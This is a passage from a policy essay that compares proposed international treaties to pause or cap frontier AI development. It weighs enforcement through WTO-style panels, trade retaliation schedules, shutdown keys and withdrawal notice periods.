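Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which governments would themselves impose and enforce a pause on a model's development if public AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. To support the use of trade incentives, Scholefield and colleagues cite a finding that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. This finding is encouraging for the WTO, but it may not apply to a security agreement that only borrows trade penalties.

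Katzke and Futerman expect an agreement on superintelligence to need little enforcement. One state could promise to hold back if the other did, and both would keep the promise because a race would endanger them. They argue that verification would not have to be perfect and that fear of war might be enough to deter cheating. This depends on both governments seeing the danger in the same way. A government that thought it could control superintelligence might expect to gain from it, even if its rival expected a disaster.

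Finke describes a technical alternative in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. The shutdown would take effect immediately, without a tribunal having to calculate anything. But the arrangement would let a state shut down a rival's lawful work, so the parties would still need someone to decide when a shutdown was justified. Finke does not assume that such keys will exist.

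### Which parts of the WTO system to adopt

The drafters of an AI agreement could choose different parts of the WTO's system for different commitments.

| AI commitment | Useful parts of the WTO system | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing foreign and domestic models in the same way | Panels, time to comply, and retaliation equal to lost trade | Appeals that the loser cannot use to block a ruling |
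| Reporting incidents | Panels and regular progress reports | Shorter deadlines, and scheduled penalties in place of lost trade |
| A cap on training runs | A neutral ruling, a limit on retaliation, and an end to it on compliance | Inspectors, temporary halts, deletion of the model, and scheduled penalties |
| A ban on AI that governments see as a threat to their survival | A neutral ruling and a limit on retaliation | Control of chips as the main safeguard, with tariffs only as an addition |

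All the parties should be able to penalize a breach of a cap on training runs, because the danger affects all of them. An arbitrator in an aircraft subsidy case suggested that several complainants could divide the permitted amount in proportion to their trade. If the schedule allowed $10 billion a year in retaliation against X, and Y bought 30 per cent of X's exports to the other parties, Y could retaliate for $3 billion. Small states could then contribute even if they couldn't put enough pressure on X alone.

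The agreement would also have to stop X from escaping the penalty by leaving. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and makes a departing state give up its large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months, partly because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time and the other parties might need to respond quickly to progress in a country outside the agreement. With either notice period, X could leave long before a WTO-style tribunal ruled against it. The tribunal's powers and the scheduled penalties should therefore still apply to any run that began before the state left.
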